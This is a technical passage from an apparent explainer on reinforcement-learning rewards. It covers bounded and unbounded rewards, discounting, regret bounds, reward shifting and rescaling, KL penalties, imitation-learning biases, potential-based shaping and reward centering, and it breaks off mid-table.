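Suppose a taxi's rewards range from −20 for a scraped bumper to 30 for a long fare. Adding 20 to each reward and then dividing by 50 puts them all between 0 and 1, so a reward of 5 becomes 0.5. Adding the same number to every reward can change the best policy when attempts differ in length, but the conversion does not change the best policy if each attempt gives exactly one reward.

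Even a method that seems to need a fixed range may not need one. Most algorithms maximise the average reward, but in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) imagine drawing a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and maximise the average logarithm of the chance of beating it. The random draw needs endpoints, but the update depends only on the gaps between rewards. Suppose three attempts earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three share the credit for the first 0.2 of the scale, the best two share the next 0.3, and the best one gets the last 0.4. Their credits are 0.067, 0.217 and 0.617, and subtracting the average of 0.3 gives advantages of about −0.233, −0.083 and 0.317. On the taxi's scale, the same rewards would be −10, 5 and 25, and each advantage would be exactly 50 times as large. An appendix to the paper covers more general bounded ranges.

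### Keeping the return finite

In a continuing task, a limit on rewards and a discount together guarantee a finite return. Suppose no reward is larger than Rmax. The highest possible return comes from earning Rmax on every step:

G = Rmax + gamma × Rmax + gamma² × Rmax + …

Multiplying G by gamma gives the same series without its first term. So G − gamma × G = Rmax, and therefore

G = Rmax / (1 − gamma)

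Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh derive the same limit. If Rmax is 1, the return can't exceed 10 with a gamma of 0.9, or 100 with a gamma of 0.99. If Rmax is 5, the limits are 50 and 500. When rewards can be negative, Rmax is the largest absolute value of a reward, and the same formula also limits how far the return can fall below zero.

Limiting rewards to [0,1] therefore doesn't limit returns to [0,1]. With a gamma of 0.99, a state can have a value of 60 even if every reward is at most 1, and a value network whose final layer squeezes every output between 0 and 1 couldn't represent that value. The limits on a network's output depend on what the output is for. A policy network outputs probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 even if the rewards are in the millions. Only a reward model outputs the reward itself, before any later rescaling.

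Bounded rewards are sufficient for a finite discounted return, but not necessary. Rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on have no upper limit, yet with a gamma of 0.9 their discounted sum is 100. Rewards of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on give an infinite sum, because each discounted term is 1.8 times the one before. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) gives the condition for a finite return as r < ∞. Read literally, that condition is too weak to guarantee a finite return, since every reward in the doubling sequence satisfies it. The guarantee requires a single limit that covers all the rewards.

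### Endless sums without a discount

Limiting rewards to a fixed range can't replace discounting in a task that never ends. Suppose two robots guard a warehouse forever, and one earns 1 on every step while the other earns 2. Without a discount, both returns are infinite, so comparing them gives a tie even though the second robot is doing better. A third robot earns 1 and −1 in turn. Its running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles, so its return is undefined.

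Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking one robot at least as high as another if, from some step onward, its expected running total is never lower. The robot that earns 2 then ranks above the one that earns 1. But some pairs remain unranked. If a fourth robot waits for one step and then copies the third, its running total goes 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, so each is ahead half the time.

Another option is to compare the average reward per step, which is 1 for the first guard, 2 for the second and 0 for the other two. When rewards are bounded, the average is too, but it ignores any gain that happens only once. A robot that earns 1,000 on its first step and 1 on every later step has the same average as the first guard.

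### What a range does in a proof

Theorists judge a learning algorithm mainly by its regret and its sample complexity. Regret is the total expected return lost, over all episodes so far, by not always using the best policy. Sample complexity is the number of episodes the algorithm needs to find a policy within a chosen error of the best one. To prove a limit on either, theorists have to know how quickly an average of samples approaches the true average, which depends on how widely the samples can vary.

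Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin of error for an average. For n independent samples between 0 and 1, there is at least a 95% chance that their average is within √(3.69 / (2n)) of the true average. With 1,000 samples, the margin is about 0.043. If the samples lie between 0 and B, the margin is B times as wide, and it takes B² times as many samples to bring it back to the original width. For B = 10, the margin with 1,000 samples is about 0.43, and reducing it to 0.043 takes 100,000 samples.

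Bounds on learning change in the same way. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, note that if the limit on an episode's total reward rises from 1 to B, their bound on regret grows in proportion to B. The leading term in a typical sample-complexity bound grows with B² if the permitted error stays fixed at, say, 0.01. Much of this growth is only a change of units, like measuring a shortfall in cents instead of dollars. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, define the permitted error as a fraction of the largest possible total, so B drops out.

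If rewards have no limit, their average can be hard to estimate. Suppose a slot machine pays 2 million once in a million pulls and nothing otherwise, so its average payout is 2. Someone who pulls it 1,000 times has a 99.9% chance of seeing only zeros. If no payout could exceed 1, those zeros would be strong evidence that the average was below 0.01. Without a limit, or some other restriction on extreme payouts, they are almost no evidence about the average.

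### A limit on each reward or on the total

Suppose every episode has H steps. Older proofs usually assumed that each reward was at most 1, so the total could reach H. Zanette and Brunskill (2019) explain in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* that dividing every reward by H makes the total at most 1. But a total of at most 1 also allows "spiky" rewards, such as the corridor robot's single reward of 1 at the exit. In a 100-step episode, the older assumption would limit that reward to 0.01 after the division.

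Raising the limit on each reward from 1/H to 1 makes the range H times as wide. By the rule above, the number of samples should then grow by a factor of H², which is 10,000 for episodes of 100 steps. Li and colleagues report the same factor for the main term of two older results.

Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *The Dependence of Sample Complexity Lower Bounds on Planning Horizon*, suspected that the older assumption obscured how the number of steps affects a task's difficulty. Researchers regarded tasks with many steps as very hard, yet the best bounds barely depended on the number of steps. Jiang and Agarwal asked whether longer episodes provably require more training episodes when only the total reward is limited. They conjectured that the number of training episodes required grows at least as fast as some power of H, the number of steps in an episode.

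The conjecture turned out to be false. Zanette and Brunskill removed H from the main part of their regret bound but not from the smaller terms. By 2020 another group had an algorithm for which the number of episodes grew only with a power of the logarithm of H. Li and colleagues then removed H altogether, at the price of a bound that grew exponentially with the number of situations. Zhang and colleagues brought that growth down to a polynomial, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved a regret bound that, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

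√(S × A × K) + S⁸ × A³

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. The first term matches the best achievable for contextual bandits, which are tasks with only one decision per episode. After enough episodes, then, having many steps makes learning no harder in the worst case than having one, apart from the logarithms.

The number of episodes needed can be very large. The corridor has five squares and two moves, so the second term is about 3.1 million. The robot can't lose more than 1 per episode when the total reward is at most 1, so the bound is useless for the first three million episodes. In the earlier Q-learning example, the robot had a positive estimate for "right" in every square after four episodes. The bound is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't predict how long the corridor would take. The theorem also requires the environment to follow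 the same rules on every step. If the rules can change between steps, the regret grows with √H. All of these results are stated in episodes, so they don't account for the extra steps needed to run longer episodes.

### Learning from rewards with no upper limit

Prices, network delays and river levels occasionally take enormous values. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, and some have infinite variance. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) replaces the limit on rewards with a weaker condition. The size of the reward, raised to the power 1 + ε, must have a finite average for some ε above 0 and up to 1. When ε is 1, this means the variance is finite.

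An ordinary average works badly here because one extreme sample can distort it. If an action earns rewards of 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 300, 2, 3 and 1, the average is 35. The median-of-means method splits the list into three blocks, averages each to get 2, 101 and 2, and takes the middle value, which is 2. Another method counts samples above a cut-off as 0 and raises the cut-off as more data arrive. Zhuang and Sui use this second method in their version of Q-learning and compare it with the fixed clipping common in game-playing programs, though that clipping serves a different purpose.

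When rewards have finite variance, Zhuang and Sui's method achieves regret of the same order as with bounded rewards, growing with the square root of the number of steps. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) extends this result to some tasks with too many situations to list in a table. Heavier tails slow learning. If ε is 0.5, regret grows with the number of steps to the power 2/3, which is 10,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for the square root. Zhuang and Sui prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate.

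Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows an adversary to choose the distribution of losses (negative rewards) in each episode, and its algorithm achieves much lower regret when the distribution stays fixed. The algorithm needs the heaviness of the tails as an input. *Quantile of Means* (2026) covers losses of finite but unknown variance, provided they are never negative and their expected total is bounded.

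Economists have the same problem in planning, even without learning. They often use the logarithm of a household's consumption as its reward, and this falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The usual way to calculate values is to start with a guess and repeatedly replace each estimate with the best available sum of reward and discounted next value. If rewards are bounded, each round multiplies the largest error by gamma or less. With a gamma of 0.9, an error of 10 falls below 0.1 within 44 rounds. If rewards are unbounded, the largest error may be infinite, and multiplying it by gamma doesn't reduce it.

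*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the standard remedy of dividing the error in each situation by a weight that is larger where values are more extreme. The weights must not grow too fast from one step to the next. If they grow by at most 5% per step, each round multiplies the weighted error by at most 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the method still works. If they grow by 20%, the factor could reach 1.08, and the method is no longer guaranteed to work. *Dynamic Optimal Choice When Rewards are Unbounded Below* (2019) gives a more direct solution for some problems, rewriting the equation for the values so that an unbounded problem becomes a bounded one.

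### The St Petersburg gamble

All of these results on learning still need rewards to have a finite average. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a gamble that doesn't have one. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected prize (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8, and so on), so the expected prize is infinite. An agent that maximises expected reward would pay any fixed sum to play, though half of all games pay only 2.

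This conflicts with the continuity axiom. The gamble is better than a certain 10, which is better than nothing, so the axiom requires some probability p at which a chance p of playing, and nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as the certain 10. If the game stops after 100 tosses and pays nothing when all of them land tails, its expected prize is 100 and the break-even chance is 0.1. If it stops after a million tosses, the break-even chance is 0.00001. The unlimited game has no break-even chance, because any chance above zero of playing it has infinite expected value and a chance of zero is worth nothing.

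In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed using the logarithm of the prize as its utility, which makes the gamble exactly as good as a guaranteed prize of 4. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prizes are 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on, their logarithms double each time and the expected utility is infinite again. Only a limit on utility itself prevents this for every possible set of prizes.

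In reinforcement learning, what matters is the return, and limiting it requires both a limit on rewards and a discount. Without a discount, a reward of 1 per step can recreate the gamble if the episode lasts 2 steps with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, and so on. If rewards have no limit, the whole prize could arrive in a single step, so a discount would make no difference. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a gamma of 0.9, no return exceeds 10, so every gamble has a finite value.

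People who accept unbounded utility have several replies. One is to apply the axioms only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, as Bowling and colleagues do. Their theorem then allows returns of any size but doesn't cover the St Petersburg gamble. This restriction seems reasonable for a machine with a known, finite lifetime, but less so for a designer who can't put a limit on the prizes. Another reply is to give up continuity for infinite gambles and compare them outcome by outcome, as the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008. If 1 is added to every prize in the St Petersburg gamble, his rule ranks the new gamble above the original, although both have infinite expected value. The rule requires matching the outcomes of the two gambles, which isn't always possible.

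They can also point out that bounded utility has an odd consequence. Suppose an agent's return must lie between 0 and 10, and it can have 9.9 for certain. It will refuse any gamble with a 2% chance of a zero return, however good the other outcome is, because the remaining 98% can add at most 9.8 to its expected return. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have proved that any agent that ranks gambles must either refuse enormous gains to avoid tiny extra risks, give up a sure thing for a minute chance of something vast, or violate transitivity.

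## What happens if every reward is multiplied or shifted?

Adding 20 to each of the taxi's rewards and then dividing by 50 converted them to the range from 0 to 1. Adding the same number to every reward is called shifting, and multiplying or dividing every reward by the same positive number is called rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change the best policy unless the algorithm also maximises something besides reward. Shifting doesn't change it in a task that never ends, but can reverse it in a task that the agent can end early or prolong.

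### Multiplying every reward

If every reward is k times as large, k comes out of the sum as a common factor:

new return = k × r₀ + gamma × k × r₁ + gamma² × k × r₂ + … = k × old return

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k doesn't change which of two policies has the higher expected return, but multiplying by a negative k reverses their order.

In the corridor, an exit reward of 10 instead of 1 raises the return of the direct walk from 0.729 to 7.29 and that of the six-move walk from 0.59 to 5.9. The gap between them is ten times as wide, but the direct walk is still better. With an exit reward of −1, the direct walk returns −0.729, the six-move walk returns −0.59, and never leaving returns 0. Never leaving was the worst policy and is now the best, which is why a misplaced minus sign in a reward function does so much damage.

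The proof holds for both episodic and continuing tasks, and it is why a goal determines its rewards only up to a positive factor. Rescaling by such a factor leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the size of every update, so it can affect how quickly an algorithm finds that policy.

### A penalty that doesn't grow with the reward

Developers who train language models often add a penalty for straying from the model they started with, called the reference policy. The penalty is a weight, beta, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To compute it, one divides the new probability of each answer by its reference probability, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answers the new policy gives. The algorithm then maximises

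expected reward − beta × KL divergence

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the first term but not the second, so the two-line proof no longer applies.

This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That requires reward − beta × log(new probability / reference probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

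new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / beta)

where ∝ means that one divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, which earn 1 and 0, and beta is 1. The formula gives weights of 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the best policy gives the better answer about 73% of the time. If the rewards are 10 and 0, the weights are about 11,013 and 0.5, and the best policy gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

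The scores of three policies show the order changing:

| Chance of the better answer | KL divergence | Score with rewards 1 and 0 | Score with rewards 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 9.31 |

With the smaller rewards, always giving the better answer is the worst of the three options. Compared with an even split, it raises the expected reward by 0.5 but adds a penalty of 0.69. With the larger rewards, the penalty hardly matters.

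Multiplying beta by 10 as well would restore the original answer, since only the ratio of reward to beta appears in the formula. Adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing here, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor. An entropy bonus has the same effect as the penalty. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) treats the bonus as the special case of the penalty in which the reference policy gives every action the same probability. It also notes that physicists have long known the exponential form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

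In practice, beta is often tiny. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between two rewards, divided by beta, the "sharpness factor". If the rewards are 1 and 0 and beta is 0.001, the factor is 1,000, and the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the better answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits.

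Jia and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with factors of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy levelled off sooner with larger factors, while learning was slower and final accuracy lower with smaller ones. But even a factor of 200 multiplies the odds by about 10⁸⁷, so the three runs had practically the same target. Their results probably differed because training moved towards that target at different speeds. Jia and colleagues say the comparison doesn't isolate the factor as the cause, because it changed both the rewards and beta.

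Rescaling rewards does not change the relative probabilities of answers that earn equal rewards. If the reference policy gives one correct answer nine times as often as another and both earn 1, the best policy keeps that ratio at any reward scale and any beta. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this is one reason reinforcement learning makes models repeat themselves. To counter this, they raise the reward of good but rare answers. In this example, adding beta × log 9, or about 2.2 × beta, to the rarer answer's reward would make the two equally likely.

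### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding c to every reward adds c + gamma × c + gamma² × c + … to the return. In a continuing task, this sum equals c / (1 − gamma) whatever the agent does. With a gamma of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 10, so the ranking of policies can't change.

An episode that ends after T steps collects the addition only T times, which is worth

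c × (1 − gammaᵀ) / (1 − gamma)

The fraction that multiplies c is the discounted length of the episode, which depends on the policy. In the corridor it is 3.44 for the direct walk, 4.69 for the six-move walk and 10 for a robot that never leaves. Adding 1 to every reward gives returns of 4.17, 5.28 and 10, so the robot should now stay in the corridor forever.

A much smaller shift is enough. In square 4, the robot can leave and collect 1 + c, or stay forever and collect 10c. Staying is better when c exceeds 1/9. If every episode has the same length, the shift adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

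*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small test tasks built around this effect. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of ten steps, or it can step from one of them into a third state, which ends the episode. Every reward is 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. If leaving takes two moves, then in EarlyTerm+ leaving earns 2 and staying earns 10, so the agent should stay. In EarlyTerm−, leaving earns −2 and staying earns −10, so it should leave.

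Adding 2 to every reward turns EarlyTerm− into EarlyTerm+. All rewards within each task are identical, so the differences between them are zero in both tasks, but the best policies are opposites.

### Why zero matters when episodes can end

Once an episode has ended, its remaining value is 0, like the exit in the corridor. An agent that can end the episode is therefore choosing between 0 and the future reward it would get by continuing. Ending gives up reward if ordinary steps earn positive rewards, and avoids further penalties if they earn negative ones.

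One can also treat the end as a state that the agent never leaves and where it earns 0 on every step. A shift changes the task because it leaves those zeros unchanged. If the designer adds 1 to them too, the steps after the exit are worth 10 when they begin, or 0.9 × 10 = 9 when discounted back to the move that reaches the exit. With this extra reward, the direct walk returns 4.17 + 0.729 × 9 = 10.73. Staying forever instead of exiting returns 10, so the gap is 0.73, the same as before the shift.

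Most software sets the value after an episode ends to zero, on the assumption that this is neutral. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) points out that it is neutral only if rewards average zero. He tested two algorithms on a simulated double pendulum that has to stay upright, once with an offset that made every reward positive and once with an offset that made every reward negative.

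In one simulator, the two algorithms scored about 5,500 and 8,700 with positive rewards, but both scored about 36 with negative rewards. Assuming a lower value after the episode ends raised the scores with negative rewards to about 6,000 and 8,100. On another task, reaching for a target, the standard method did better with negative rewards in one simulator and with positive rewards in the other, so neither sign is the better choice in every case.

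Whether rewards count after an episode ends can matter as much as the rewards before it. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained a simulated humanoid to move forward as fast as possible, with a penalty of 10 whenever it was about to fall and had to restart. Rewards after the restart counted in the continuing version but not in the episodic version, where a fall therefore also meant losing all the reward the robot might have received later.

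Wan and colleagues then ran both kinds of policy for 10,000 steps of the continuing task. With the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, the policy from episodic training restarted about once and earned 6.2 per step, while the policy from continuing training restarted about 164 times and earned 8.0 per step. Each policy suited the task it had trained on, and they differed because a fall ended the rewards only in the episodic task.

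### Imitation learning and the urge to stay or leave

The same effect has misled researchers who train agents to copy experts. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner's reward rises with D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

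Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show what goes wrong even if the discriminator is perfect. Suppose every expert action earns R, every other action earns 0, and the learner is one step from completing the task. Finishing earns R and ends the episode. If the learner instead makes a wrong move, corrects it and repeats this forever, it earns 0, R, 0, R and so on, which is worth

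gamma × R / (1 − gamma²)

With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.9, looping is worth 4.7R, so the learner does best by never finishing. Looping earns more than finishing whenever gamma is above about 0.618, and most engineers use values much closer to 1. Researchers call this incentive to keep going survival bias.

Always-negative rewards produce the opposite, termination bias, in which the learner tries to end the episode quickly. This can look like success. Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so that the reward was the same negative number on every step and contained no information about the expert. In their simpler grid worlds, where the episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, the agent still learned to complete the task.

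Always-negative rewards stop working well when the agent can end the episode without completing the task. One of the tasks tested requires the agent to open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. Agents with always-negative rewards settled on poor policies in tasks like this.

Jena and colleagues propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is 0 when D is 0.5, positive when an action looks more like the expert's and negative when it looks less like it. If a wrong move earns −R instead of 0, the endless loop in the example is worth −R / (1 + gamma), or about −0.53R, and finishing is better at any gamma. This assumes a perfect discriminator. A real one whose outputs are slightly too high or too low on average would bring the bias back.

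Freire and colleagues' tests show how easily the bias gets into published comparisons. They ran three implementations of GAIL on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. Two matched the expert when the agent should stay and did worse than random when it should leave. The third did the opposite. Researchers who tried only one task could have judged an implementation excellent or useless because of the sign of its rewards.

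### Adding rewards that cancel out

Designers often want to add hints to a reward function, not just a constant. A robot that earns nothing until it reaches a distant exit may wander for a long time, so a designer might reward it for getting closer. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the standard example of how such hints can fail: an agent on a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for riding towards its goal learned to ride in circles.

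The paper itself, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), gives a way to add hints without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a number for each situation, called its potential and written Φ, and adds this bonus to the reward for every step:

bonus = gamma × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Suppose each of the first four squares in the corridor has a potential equal to its number, and the exit has a potential of 0. With a gamma of 0.9, moving from square 2 to square 3 earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and moving back earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, so the robot can't gain reward by going back and forth.

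More generally, the potential that one step adds cancels against the potential that the next step subtracts. Over an episode of n steps, only the two ends are left:

new return = old return + gammaⁿ × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

If the last potential is 0, the return of every walk from square 1 falls by exactly 1. The direct walk now has a return of −0.27, the six-move walk has −0.41, and a robot that never leaves gets −1. They rank in the same order as before, but every step now gives the robot some guidance.

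The guarantee can fail if an episode ends somewhere with a potential other than zero. Suppose there is an open stairwell beside square 2, and the episode ends with no reward if the robot falls in. If the stairwell has the same potential as square 2, falling in after two moves gives a return of 0 + 0.81 × 2 − 1 = 0.62, which is higher than the −0.27 for reaching the exit. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end, including at a time limit, makes the return for reaching the exit higher again.

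Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that, when only the goal earns a reward, this fix gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return, whether it ended one step away or a hundred. To avoid this, they keep the non-zero potentials and train two learners at once. One learns from the altered rewards and selects the actions, while the other learns from the original rewards using the same experience and provides the final policy. They prove that this recovers the best policy if the algorithm can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, as Q-learning can.

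Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the rewards other than positive rescaling and potential-based bonuses will alter the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make some other changes. If the robot earned 0.05 each time it bumped into the wall at square 1, bumping forever would be worth 0.5, less than the 0.729 for walking to the exit, so the best policy would stay the same. In a corridor of nine squares, the walk would be worth only 0.48, so the robot should stay at the wall. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by working out all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

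### A shift as a change of starting point

A shift is a potential-based bonus. If every situation has a potential of −10 and gamma is 0.9, each step adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. The end of the episode must have a potential of 0, so the final step adds 10 instead of 1. That difference of 9 is the extra reward that kept the direct walk better than staying in the corridor.

This connection also explains how a shift can affect learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. As Cipollone and colleagues note, Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that Q-learning with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as Q-learning with no bonus and a starting table raised by Φ. So in a continuing task with a gamma of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward is equivalent to starting every estimate 10 lower.

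Suppose a machine has one lever that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 2, and an agent always pulls the lever with the higher estimated reward. Both estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent happens to pull the worse lever first. That lever's estimate rises to 0.5 while the other stays at 0, so the agent never tries the better lever.

If the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, the levers give rewards of −2 and −1. After the first pull, the estimate for the worse lever falls to −1, and the untried lever, still at 0, now looks better. The agent tries it and in time learns to prefer it. A negative shift makes the starting estimates optimistic, so each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, and it switches to one it hasn't tried. A positive shift makes the starting estimates pessimistic, so the agent keeps choosing actions it has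 already tried.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) extend this idea from tables to neural networks in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. They placed an agent in one corner of a maze, with a single reward of 1 in the opposite corner. Q-learning with a negative shift found the goal much faster than Q-learning with occasional random moves or with a bonus for rarely visited places.

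They recommend positive shifts for learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the agent can't test its guesses and should avoid overrating unrecorded actions. They argue that a shift doesn't change the best policy because it adds the same b / (1 − gamma) to every value, but this holds only in continuing tasks. In a maze that ends at the goal, a negative shift still leaves the best policy unchanged, because it increases the penalty for delay and the shortest route was already the best. A positive shift could teach the agent to stay away from the goal.

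### Subtracting the average reward

Because the size of a shift can affect learning so much, an algorithm could remove the shift. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this for continuing tasks by estimating the average reward per step and subtracting it from every reward.

A loop of three states, A, B and C, shows the benefit of centering, which means subtracting the average reward from every reward. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn 0, so the average reward is 1. With a gamma of 0.8, the values of the states are about 6.1, 3.9 and 4.9. With a gamma of 0.99, they are about 101, 99 and 100. Almost all of each value is now the same constant, 100, which is the average reward divided by 1 − gamma and doesn't help in choosing actions. A network whose estimates are off by 2% could easily rank the states in the wrong order. After centering, the values are about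 1, −1 and 0, and raising gamma further barely changes them.

A simple running average of past rewards works if the agent is learning about the policy it is following. A Q-learning agent usually isn't, because it learns about the best actions while taking some random ones to explore. Naik and colleagues therefore adjust their estimate of the average reward in proportion to the temporal-difference error, which is also used to correct the value estimates.

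In one test, an agent accepted or rejected jobs for a group of servers and earned 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each job it accepted, depending on the job's priority. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward substantially changed how ordinary Q-learning behaved, although the best policy stayed the same. With centering, the learning curves were similar for all the shifts. At a gamma of 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it.

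Wan and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in 2025, with four widely used algorithms and 15 continuing tasks for simulated robots. When they added 100 to every reward without centering, performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, often to the level of random actions or below. Centering removed the damage. It also helped when there was no added shift, by very different amounts:

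| Algorithm | Average gain from centering, 15 tasks | Average without the Swimmer task |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 8.5% | 7% |

The figure for SAC comes almost entirely from Swimmer, a snake-like robot, where the gain was 2,273%. Wan and colleagues measure gains relative to how far the uncentered algorithm beat random actions. None of the algorithms did well on Swimmer without centering, so a modest improvement there becomes a very large percentage. The typical benefit for SAC and PPO is a few per cent. On six Atari games, centering improved the DQN algorithm by about 11% on average.

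The comparison also slightly favours centering, because the centered algorithms had an extra setting to tune and Wan and colleagues report the best result over all the settings they tried. Naik and colleagues found that centering let them raise gamma almost to 1 without hurting performance. On these larger tasks, performance still fell as gamma rose, but much less than without centering.

None of this applies to episodic tasks. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the agent receives −1 on every step until it reaches the goal. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward 0, and an agent that wanders forever does as well as one that takes the shortest path.

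## What do the relative sizes of rewards say about which outcome is preferred?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so a designer could express the same goal with a highest reward of 10, 100 or 0.1. Comparing a reward of 10 with a reward of 1 in the same task is informative, but how informative depends on the kind of scale the rewards use.

### Order, gaps and zero points

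Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of finish but not the gaps between finishers. Temperatures in Celsius form an interval scale, where gaps can also be compared, so the rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice the rise from 10 to 20. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Distances form a ratio scale. Zero means no distance at all, so 20 kilometres is twice as far as 10.

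An agent that can choose any outcome with certainty needs to know only the order of the rewards. It chooses the same outcome whether the rewards are 10 and 1 or 2 and 1. When the outcomes depend on chance, the differences between rewards also matter, because the expected utility of a gamble is an average, which depends on how far apart the rewards are.

Utilities for whole outcomes form an interval scale. Bowling and colleagues state the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as saying that preferences fix the utilities except for a positive multiplier and an added constant. Suppose delivering nothing has a utility of 0, a small parcel 1 and a large parcel 10. Doubling these and adding 50 gives 50, 52 and 70, which lead to the same choice between any two gambles. The large parcel's utility drops from ten times the small one's to about 1.35 times, but the step from nothing to a large parcel is still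 ten times the step from nothing to a small one.

Rewards for single steps form a ratio scale if an episode can end early, because 0 then has a definite meaning, which is the reward for each step after the end. In a continuing task, the zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale.

### Measuring a gap with gambles

A designer can work out the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards by choosing between gambles, without assigning a number to each outcome. Suppose they are offered either a small parcel for certain or a gamble that yields a large parcel or nothing. They prefer the small parcel when the gamble's chance of success is below 10%, prefer the gamble when it is above 10%, and have no preference at exactly 10%. The difference in reward between nothing and a small parcel is then a tenth of the difference between nothing and a large one.

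Bowling and colleagues extend this to gaps between four different outcomes. To express the idea that A beats B by α times as much as C beats D, they start with utilities:

u(A) − u(B) = α × (u(C) − u(D))

Moving the negative terms across gives u(A) + α × u(D) = u(B) + α × u(C). Dividing both sides by 1 + α makes the weights on each side add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities:

1/(1 + α) chance of A, otherwise D = 1/(1 + α) chance of B, otherwise C

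The equation no longer contains utilities, and its equals sign now means that the designer is indifferent between two gambles. Suppose α is 3. In the first gamble, a large parcel arrives safely with probability 1/4, and otherwise a small parcel gets lost. In the second, the large parcel gets lost with probability 1/4, and otherwise the small one arrives safely. A designer who is indifferent between these gambles considers safe arrival three times as important for the large parcel as for the small one. If they prefer the first gamble, the ratio is above 3.

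The method assumes that a person's choices satisfy the axioms. Someone who chooses as people often do in Allais's example would give different ratios for different gambles, so no single set of numbers would fit their choices.

### One for certain, or a chance of ten

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, and another gives 10 with probability 0.15 and otherwise nothing. The table shows what happens to the choice when a designer squashes the rewards by taking square roots, or clips them at 1:

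| Rewards used | Certain prize | Average of the gamble | Better action | Chance of winning at which the gamble draws level |
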